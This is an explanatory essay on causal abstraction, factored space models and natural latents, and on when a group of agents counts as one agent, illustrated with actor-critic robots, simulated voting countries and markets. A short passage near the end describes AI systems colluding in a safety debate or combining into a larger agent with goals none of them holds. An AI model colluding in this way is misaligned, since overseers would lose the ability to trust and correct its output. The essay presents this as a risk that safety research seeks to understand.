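Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, show that the test can be too easy to pass if the modeller allows only a few interventions. In one of their examples, two models each have two variables. The second variable copies the first in one model, and the variables are unrelated in the other. Suppose an experimenter can change only the first variable in the copying model, and can only set both variables to the same value in the unrelated model. The variables then match after every permitted intervention, so each model passes as a summary of the other. Beckers and Halpern solve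 this by letting the translation of states determine the translation of interventions. Here each state translates to itself, so changing only the first variable in one model must correspond to doing the same in the other, and the two models then give different results.

They also consider which coarse variables an experimenter can set separately. Imagine a grid of 100 by 100 pixels, with one variable for the number of black pixels in the upper half and another for the number in the left half. The two halves share 2,500 pixels, so if the upper half is all black, the left half must contain at least 2,500 black pixels. An experimenter therefore can't set the two numbers independently. Kenton and colleagues' advice on choosing variables rules out such pairs for this reason.

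Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, distinguish two reasons for grouping detailed values together. The values may have the same effects, or the same causes may influence them in the same way. For example, the number of votes for a proposal might capture everything about how an advertisement affected a group of voters, but it would be a poor summary of what those votes caused if a politician later rewarded individual supporters. Tests of agency examine both what influences a decision and what the decision brings about, so they need variables that are suitable in both respects.

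Beckers and Halpern ask when a model of someone's beliefs and desires is a faithful abstraction of a model of their neurons. If such a model were a faithful abstraction for the mouse on the ice, an experimenter could predict the effect of changing one of the mouse's beliefs without tracing that effect through its brain. This would be good evidence that the beliefs were more than a convenient description.

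But passing the test doesn't make a set of variables the right one for finding agents. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that leaving variables out can also produce a consistent model. All three models of the thermometer could therefore be consistent with the same detailed model of the workshop, even though Kenton and colleagues' procedure labels the models' variables differently.

### Causal order between levels of description

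Causal abstraction keeps coarse and detailed variables in separate models. In *Factored Space Models*, Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) want to put them in the same model, which is difficult with an ordinary causal graph. Suppose a heater responds to the average of several thermometers, with some noise. Someone who knows the average learns nothing more about the heater from the individual readings, and someone who knows the readings learns nothing more from the average, because they can calculate it. No causal graph can represent both facts and also show that the heater depends on the thermometers.

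A factored space model starts from independent sources of randomness instead of arrows. Every variable is a function of some of these sources, and its history, H, is the smallest set of sources that determines it. Two definitions follow:

- X and Y are structurally independent if their histories have no source in common: H(X) ∩ H(Y) = ∅.
- X is before Y if Y's history contains all of X's: H(X) ⊆ H(Y).

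Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are independent for every possible choice of probabilities for the sources. This excludes independence that holds only by coincidence. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins, the result of the first is independent of whether the two match, but this independence isn't structural because it disappears if the second coin is slightly biased. The theorem also covers independence given a third variable, using a version of the history that takes that variable into account.

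These definitions can sometimes reveal causal order where a graph of the original variables couldn't. Suppose the second neighbour copies the first neighbour's diary but gets 10% of the entries wrong, whatever they are. The first diary has "rain" on 30% of days, so the probabilities are as follows:

| | Second diary: rain | Second diary: dry |
|---|---|---|
| First diary: rain | 27% | 3% |
| First diary: dry | 7% | 63% |

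The diaries differ on 10% of the days when the first has "rain" and on 10% of the days when it has "dry". They differ on 7/34, or 21%, of the days when the second has "rain", but on only 3/66, or 5%, of the days when it has "dry". Whether the diaries differ is therefore independent of the first entry but not of the second.

If this independence is structural, the first entry and the disagreement have no source in common. Anyone who knows the second entry and whether the diaries disagree can work out the first entry, so every source in the first entry's history must also be in the history of the second entry or of the disagreement. None is in the disagreement's history, so all are in the second entry's, which makes the first entry earlier. The first neighbour could have produced the same probabilities by copying the second, but only with exactly those error rates of 21% and 5%.

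This reasoning can't show who copied whom when two diaries always agree. Their entries are the same function of the same sources, so they have the same history, and neither is strictly before the other. Garrabrant and colleagues also don't define interventions, so even when their method gives an order, it doesn't show what would happen if someone changed an entry.

The framework does fit one of Garrabrant's earlier ideas about agents. In *Saving Time*, he wanted an abstract model of an action's consequences to come before the action. In a factored space model, a summary never comes after its details, because it can depend only on sources that the details depend on. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that this kind of theory could help explain systems whose actions are caused by their model of the consequences, but do not develop the idea.

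### Learning a causal summary from data

Researchers usually test for causal abstraction by proposing a coarse model and checking whether it fits. This doesn't work when nobody understands the system well enough to propose a model. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) describes how to learn the coarse model from detailed measurements instead.

Saulus and colleagues assume that the detailed variables affect one another only through a small number of hidden factors. In a large building, for example, a hundred thermometers might affect fifty heaters only through the average temperature of each floor. The factors have no noise of their own, so the detailed variables that feed into a factor determine it. They prove that a model containing only the factors is then a causal abstraction of the detailed model, and that it remains one whatever the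 probabilities of the noise.

To recover the factors uniquely, they further assume that each factor has at least one detailed variable that affects only that factor, and at least one that is affected only by that factor. They call these variables anchors. In the building, each floor would need a thermometer that contributed only to that floor's average and a heater that responded only to that average. Most of the other variables could involve several factors. Under this assumption, the detailed causal graph determines how the factors connect to the measurements, apart from the order in which the factors are listed. If each factor is a linear function of the measurements, one can recover its values up to a change of scale and starting point. Otherwise, any one-to-one relabelling of its values might fit equally well.

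Saulus and colleagues tested the method on simulated systems with up to 128 detailed variables and 8 factors. Across 13 settings in which at least some of the equations were linear, the average correlation between the learned factors and the true ones was 0.83. When they mixed the true factors together in some of these settings, the correlation was still between 0.64 and 0.70, so 0.83 is less impressive than it seems. With no linear equations, the correlation fell to 0.63, although a measure that allows for curved relationships gave 0.70 to 0.79. The method also needed to be given the true number of factors. It learned partly from intervention data, so these results don't show that one can discover causal summaries from observation alone.

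Saulus and colleagues also trained five small neural networks to tell whether numbers up to a million are divisible by 6. A person would probably check divisibility by 2 and by 3. They looked for three factors in the activity of each network's 96 hidden neurons. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. The match with divisibility by 3 was much weaker, at 0.32 on a measure that allows for curved relationships, but still stronger than for irrelevant properties such as divisibility by 7, which scored at most 0.14. The networks may have learned a different method. The researchers did not test whether changing a factor changed the network's answer, so the experiment shows that the factors track something relevant but not that they control the answer.

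### Bacteria, markets and selection

Wentworth began studying abstraction because he wanted to understand agents. In a 2022 AXRP interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he describes two systems that people easily think of as agents but find hard to analyse that way.

The first is the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims towards sugar. Its small size makes its measurements very noisy, so it tracks how the sugar concentration changes over time. It keeps swimming if the concentration is rising, but stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction if the concentration is falling. Chemical groups on a molecule at its surface record the recent trend. Biologists talk about the bacterium gathering information and making decisions, but their models consist of equations for its chemistry. Wentworth wants a method for deriving the bacterium's goals and world model from such equations.

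His other example is a financial market. According to some well-known theorems, a system that nobody can exploit through a series of trades should maximise expected utility. Nobody can exploit an ideal market this way, but Wentworth found that it need not have a utility function. Suppose the traders in a market together hold 100 shares each of Apple and Google, and later hold 150 of each. They might then be willing to swap the shares one for one or two for one, depending on whether the earlier trades had enriched people who prefer Apple. A utility function that depended only on the total holdings would give the same rate in both cases. Wentworth concludes that the theorems' idea of an agent needs revision.

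His *Selection Theorems* (2021), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed a way to find better ideas. A selection theorem describes what sort of agent a process such as evolution or machine learning tends to produce. It might show what form the agent's goals take, or whether the agent has a world model. The post points out, for instance, that theorists often define utility over states of the world, while human goals seem to concern latent variables in people's world models.

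One existing result applies to agents with an internal state, such as a market whose wealth can be distributed in different ways. Such an agent may have several utility functions and avoid any strategy if an alternative is better by one of them and no worse by the others. *Selection Theorems* acknowledges that the result reveals very little about world models or internal structure. The result also shows only that other strategies are inferior, not that a selection process would eliminate them. The theorems by Richens and Everitt answer a different part of the question by showing what any sufficiently adaptable system must have learned.

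No physical law marks where an agent ends, so this programme turns to abstraction. Wentworth argues in the AXRP interview that an agent is an abstraction, and that its boundary with its environment is the boundary of that abstraction. He also suggests thinking of agents as systems that optimise things far away. Since most detailed information is lost over a distance, such a system could influence only the abstract features of distant things. This plausibly explains what agents can affect at a distance, but it leaves open how optimising something differs from merely influencing it, as a hurricane does.

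Natural latents don't yet provide the missing definition. Suppose a hundred cages each hold a mouse. The cheese is usually on the left in half the cages and usually on the right in the others, and every mouse usually goes to the side where the cheese is. The usual side in each cage is a natural latent, because one can work it out from either the mouse's habit or the usual place of the cheese. It would be a natural latent whether the mice learned where the cheese was, the keeper put the cheese where each mouse already liked to go, or the mice and the keeper both favoured the side nearer the door. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the mice adapt to the cheese only if they learned where it was, and if the keeper followed the mice, the keeper adapted to them.

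Finding the boundary is difficult for a similar reason. A mouse has much the same weight and colour on Monday as on Tuesday, so an observer looking for information shared between different times might well treat it as a single thing, but the same method would also pick out a rock, which isn't an agent.

In 2022 Wentworth said the mathematics did not yet deal with agents explicitly. The 2025 theorems on natural latents still don't derive an agent's boundary or goals, because they take the division of the observations as given. Factored space models and the method of Saulus and colleagues don't derive an agent's boundary or goals either.

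Wentworth still regards the theory as groundwork. In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, which sets out his approach to AI safety, he aims to resolve confusions about agency and abstraction well enough to interpret AI systems reliably, and then to look among a system's concepts for a suitable goal to give it. In the 2025 update, he proposes checking the mathematics against many ordinary physical systems along the way.

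The existing methods could also be combined, using natural latents to find candidate variables, the test for causal abstraction to reject those with no definite effects, and Kenton and colleagues' procedure to identify agents among the rest. Observers who ended up with the same variables would then get the same labels. But this would require a theorem about when natural latents pass the causal test, and the diaries show that probabilities alone can't guarantee that they pass.

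### Shared, causal and valued

Three claims about a variable can each be true without the others: different observers would find it, it has definite effects, and people care about it. Any two laboratories could agree on a patient's total cholesterol, but changing it has no single effect on heart disease. A neighbour might toss a coin each evening and go to the pub if it lands heads. The result has a definite effect, but if it leaves no other trace, no natural latent will include it.

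People also ignore most of the variables that pass both tests. Changing the chemical groups on a bacterium's surface would change how it swims, and biologists anywhere could presumably discover this, but hardly anyone cares how many there are. People do care whether a joke is funny, but this may depend so heavily on human minds that other observers would have no reason to track it.

Wentworth's argument about human values uses a weaker connection. He observes that people care about things like trees and windows, not tiny fluctuations in quantum fields, so a good theory of abstraction would greatly narrow what their values could be about. This seems right for many values, though perhaps not for humour. Most of the work of learning those values would still remain, because knowing that people think in terms of trees doesn't show whether they want more trees.

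## When is a group of agents one agent?

An actor-critic system is a program with two parts that, once trained, seems to pursue reward as a whole, even though neither part aims at reward. The actor learns to choose whichever action the critic rates most highly, whether or not the rating is correct. The critic learns to make its ratings match the rewards that follow, and correctly predicting no reward meets that objective as well as correctly predicting a high one.

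Suppose a program of this kind controls the robot mouse on the ice, and the reward is 1 for getting the cheese. With the same ice and cheese as before, an accurate critic rates going right at 0.70 and going left at 0.30, so the actor goes right. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the ratings swap after further training, and the actor goes left.

### A diagram that hides the incentive

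Kenton and colleagues describe how an actor-critic system can mislead a safety analysis. The actor's utility is Y, the critic's rating of the actor's action. The critic's utility is W = −(R − Y)², where R is the reward, so it falls as the rating gets further from the reward. The action affects the robot's position, which affects the reward.

In 2019, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether such diagrams were reliable, because an apparently reasonable diagram of this system gives the wrong answer. It shows the critic as the only agent and the actor's choice as a chance event. The critic's ratings affect the critic's utility only through the path ratings → Y → W. An agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if the variable lies on a path from its decision to its utility. Neither the robot's position nor the reward is on this path, so the diagram implies that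 the system has no incentive to influence either.

Labelling both parts as agents corrects the diagram but doesn't restore the incentive. The path from the actor's decision to its utility is action → Y, which also doesn't pass through the position or the reward.

The mechanised causal graph shows where the incentive comes from. If an experimenter holds the critic's policy fixed, moving the cheese doesn't change the actor's policy. If the critic is free to adapt, moving the cheese changes the critic's policy, which in turn changes the actor's policy. The two together therefore adapt as an agent would.

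Kenton and colleagues draw a one-agent diagram with only the action, the position and the reward. The diagram shows the incentive, but Jørgensen and colleagues point out that it came with no argument for treating the two parts as one agent.

### When one agent can stand in for several

Jørgensen and colleagues make the argument by applying causal abstraction to models that contain agents. As in their definition of a single agent, a policy must respond rationally to every setting of the other mechanisms, given some utility function. A rationality rule specifies which responses count as rational. Under the simplest rule, best response, only policies that maximise expected utility count. A non-trivial agent must also behave differently in at least two settings.

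The extra condition excludes the rock in the pipe but still admits simple reflexes. If the utility function values all outcomes equally, even the reflex that turns a mouse towards the smell of cheese is a non-trivial agent, because it sends the mouse left or right depending on where the cheese usually is. The definition is informative only if someone specifies a more demanding goal.

To find out whether a group is one agent, the modeller builds a simpler model in which one variable replaces the group, and specifies how to translate outcomes and changes of mechanism from the detailed model into the simple one. If the two models pass the usual test for causal abstraction under every change that the translation covers, the simple model is a mechanised abstraction of the detailed one. It is a strong abstraction if an experimenter could also produce every setting of the simple model's mechanisms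 by changing the detailed system. Since a game can have several equilibria, the two models must match on all of them.

For the robot, the simple model keeps the action, the position and the reward, and leaves out the critic. In the detailed model, the critic rates each action by its chance of getting the cheese, and the actor takes the higher-rated action. In the simple model, a single agent takes the action with the higher expected reward. An action's expected reward equals its chance of getting the cheese, so the two models agree however someone changes the ice or the cheese. The actor and critic together count as one agent whose goal is reward, and the path action → position → reward explains its incentive to control its position.

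This result depends on the critic rating both actions accurately, but the critic's utility penalises only errors about the action the actor takes. Suppose the cheese is now usually on the left, and the critic correctly rates going right at 0.30 but wrongly rates going left at 0.20. The actor goes right, so the critic is not penalised for its mistake about the left. Neither part has a reason to change, yet the robot gets the cheese 30% of the time when it could get it 70% of the time. Jørgensen and colleagues avoid this problem by writing accurate ratings for both actions into their model. A real system would have to try the left often enough to discover the mistake.

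The translation also doesn't cover changes to the critic. If someone reprogrammed the critic to prefer the left, the actor would go left wherever the cheese was. The simple model predicts how the robot responds to changes in its environment, but it can't predict this response because it has no variable for the critic's reprogramming.

### Shared goals and fixed rules

The procedure by Kenton and colleagues merges agents that have the same goal, but the test by Jørgensen and colleagues can count them as separate. For example, two friends each choose between going to a café and going to a station. Meeting at the café is worth 2 to both of them, meeting at the station is worth 1, and missing each other is worth nothing. A single agent who controlled both friends would always send them to the café. But if each friend expects the other to be at the station, neither gains by going to the café alone.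 If neither chooses at random, the detailed model with two agents has two equilibria and the simple model with one agent has only one, so the friends fail the test for being one agent.

The friends pass the test under a different rationality rule, which Jørgensen and colleagues call first mover rationality. Each friend chooses assuming that the other will adapt to that choice, so both go to the café, as the single agent would. Whether the friends form one agent depends on how they reason about each other as well as on what they want.

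Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that some groups can't form a non-trivial agent. Their proposition concerns a strong abstraction in which one variable stands for several parts, and it has two conditions:

1. Each part has an independent mechanism, which stays the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms.
2. The translation preserves all the information about the variable's direct causes.

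The proof compares any two settings of the other mechanisms in the simple model. Because the abstraction is strong, an experimenter can produce both settings in the detailed system. The parts follow the same rules in both, and the translation preserves all information about what they respond to, so the variable representing them must also follow the same rule in both. A thousand rain sensors with fixed rules could therefore water a region very well without forming an agent in this sense.

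The second condition is necessary because a loss of information can look like adaptation. Suppose a sensor runs a sprinkler when the soil is dry, but not when it is damp or soaked, and a modeller records only whether the soil is soaked. In one climate, the soil is dry on 40% of days and damp on 10%, so the sprinkler runs on 80% of the days when the soil isn't soaked. In another, the soil is dry on 20% of days and damp on 60%, so the sprinkler runs on only 25% of those days. To the modeller, the sensor seems to follow a different rule in each climate, although only the weather differs.

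The proposition doesn't cover groups whose members adapt, which are the main concern for AI safety. Jørgensen and colleagues worry that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a larger agent with goals that none of them has. They hope such results could help with debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other. Debate could fail if the systems colluded.

If the parameters of language models count as their mechanisms, then models with fixed parameters have independent mechanisms, and the proposition could rule out collective agency even if the models agreed on a plan during a conversation. The choice of which variables to call mechanisms therefore matters as much for groups as for single systems.

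### Five countries and 1,000 citizens

A group might also behave only approximately like one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues explore this with a simulation of five countries that have 1,000 citizens between them. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and each citizen has a utility function of the form

utility = a × q − b × q² − d × Q²

Here q is pollution from the citizen's own country and Q is the world total. The first two terms are the benefit of polluting, which grows more slowly as pollution rises and eventually shrinks. The last term is the harm from pollution everywhere. The numbers a, b and d differ between citizens.

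The simple model treats each country as a single agent with a utility function of the same form, using A, B and D for the country's own numbers. Setting the derivative to zero gives the level of pollution that the country would choose:

q = A / (2B) − (D / B) × Q

The experimenters then reduced the value of a for many citizens by different amounts, as a tax or a campaign might. They trained a neural network on 1,000 such interventions to translate the changes in the citizens' preferences into a value of A/B for each country, and assumed that the interventions left D/B unchanged. They tested the predictions on 500 new interventions and compared them with a baseline, the level of pollution before any intervention.

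The countries used one of three voting mechanisms:

- **Vickrey-Clarke-Groves:** citizens report their preferences, and a system of payments makes it in their interest to be honest. The country chooses the level that maximises its citizens' total utility.
- **Median voting:** the country adopts the median of its citizens' votes.
- **Random dictator:** the country picks a citizen at random and follows that citizen's preferences.

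The table gives the mean absolute error in predicted pollution, added up over the five countries.

| Voting mechanism | Countries as single agents | Baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

If every citizen had average preferences, the first mechanism would lead to total pollution of about 8.3 before any intervention, so an error of 0.062 is less than 1% of that total.

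The first result was certain to be good because adding up the citizens' utility functions gives another function of the same form, so under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism each country is exactly one agent. The remaining error comes from the neural network's imperfect translation. Median voting is a better test because a different citizen may have the median vote after an intervention, so a country is not guaranteed to behave as if it had one utility function. The small error under median voting is therefore evidence that these countries behave much like single agents.

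The result for random dictators is harder to interpret, because these countries lack a stable goal but are as rational as the others on any given occasion. Once a country has picked its dictator, it acts exactly like an agent with that person's goals. The simple model fails because it has to make the same prediction whoever the dictator is.

Jørgensen and colleagues put simplicity ahead of realism, and their simulation leaves out most of politics, including parties, treaties and negotiations. The citizens' preferences have the same mathematical form as the countries'. The populations also stay fixed, so the network learned a translation for these 1,000 citizens and might fail for others.

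The simulation also compares the prediction from treating countries as agents with only one alternative, that nothing changes. A network trained to predict pollution directly from the changes in preferences, without treating countries as agents, might have done equally well. The simulation shows that one can predict the countries' behaviour by treating them as agents, but not that one needs to.

### What philosophers require of a group agent

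List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that group agents are real because social scientists can't explain the behaviour of some organised groups without treating them as agents. Economists, for example, model firms as rational and self-interested, and a profit-maximising firm may fit this description better than any person does. List argues that if we need a property to explain how something behaves, we have a provisional reason to believe that it really has that property. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields on similar grounds.

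The argument doesn't apply to every group. Treating the pedestrians on a street as an agent would explain nothing. Even coordinated action isn't enough to make a group one agent, so workers on strike and villagers who cooperate on a public project remain separate agents. But a group can be one agent even if its members disagree deeply about what it should do.

List developed this view with the philosopher Philip Pettit in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), they consider three conditions necessary and jointly sufficient for agency. In List's version, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the capacity to act on both. Jørgensen and colleagues require none of these states and look only at whether treating the group as an agent predicts its behaviour.

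Group beliefs need not match those of the members. List and Pettit, in *Group agency and supervenience*, argue that a rational group's judgment on a question can't generally be a function of its members' judgments on that same question. Suppose the three directors of a water company agree to ban sprinklers if the reservoir is low and the summer will be dry, but not otherwise:

| | Is the reservoir low? | Will the summer be dry? | Should the company ban sprinklers? |
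|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority's three answers contradict each other. The board could vote on the first two questions and let those answers settle the third. It would then ban sprinklers although two of its three directors oppose a ban. Its judgment about the ban would still depend on the directors' views, but not only on their views about the ban. The simulated countries never face this problem because each votes on a single number.

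The two approaches are closer in practice than their definitions suggest. List also draws on Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as an agent when doing so usefully predicts its behavior. They differ mainly in whether they require only good predictions, or require that treating the group as an agent explain something we couldn't explain otherwise.

### Is a market an agent?

In a market for umbrellas, three buyers would pay up to 10, 7 and 4 for one umbrella, and three sellers, with one umbrella each, would accept no less than 2, 5 and 8. At any price between 5 and 7, two buyers and two sellers trade. A single agent who wanted to maximise the total gains from trade would also choose two sales, worth (10 − 2) + (7 − 5) = 10. If a tax raises the second seller's minimum from 5 to 8, only one sale takes place in the market, and the single agent would also choose one.

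As long as the traders compete, the number of sales matches this agent's choice no matter how we change what they are willing to pay or accept. So the market passes the test by Jørgensen and colleagues for these interventions, although no trader cares about the total gains. But it would fail the test if the sellers formed a cartel. They would earn 10 − 2 = 8 by selling one umbrella at a price of 10, and only 14 − 7 = 7 by selling two at 7, so they would sell one. The sellers would then act as one agent, and the market would no longer maximise the total gains.

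Another difficulty is that a model of a market as one agent would sometimes have to include how wealth is distributed among the traders, as Wentworth's stock market example implies.

By List's standard, the umbrella market is probably not an agent even when the traders compete. Supply and demand fully explain the two sales, so treating the market as an agent adds nothing. The market also has no obvious states that represent goals. A price may carry information about scarcity, but the market doesn't compare that information with a goal to decide what to do.

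A critic could reply that someone who knew enough about every employee could explain a firm without treating it as an agent either. What counts as indispensable seems to depend partly on what the observer knows and can calculate. Jørgensen and colleagues model groups as agents partly because predicting what every member will do may take too much computation.

The behavioural test is enough to predict the effect of a tax on umbrellas, but it is less useful for deciding whom to negotiate with or hold responsible. A regulator can warn a firm that its umbrellas are dangerous, and the firm can record the warning, change its plans and promise to recall them. The umbrella market has no procedure for making such a promise, so the regulator would have to approach the sellers one by one.
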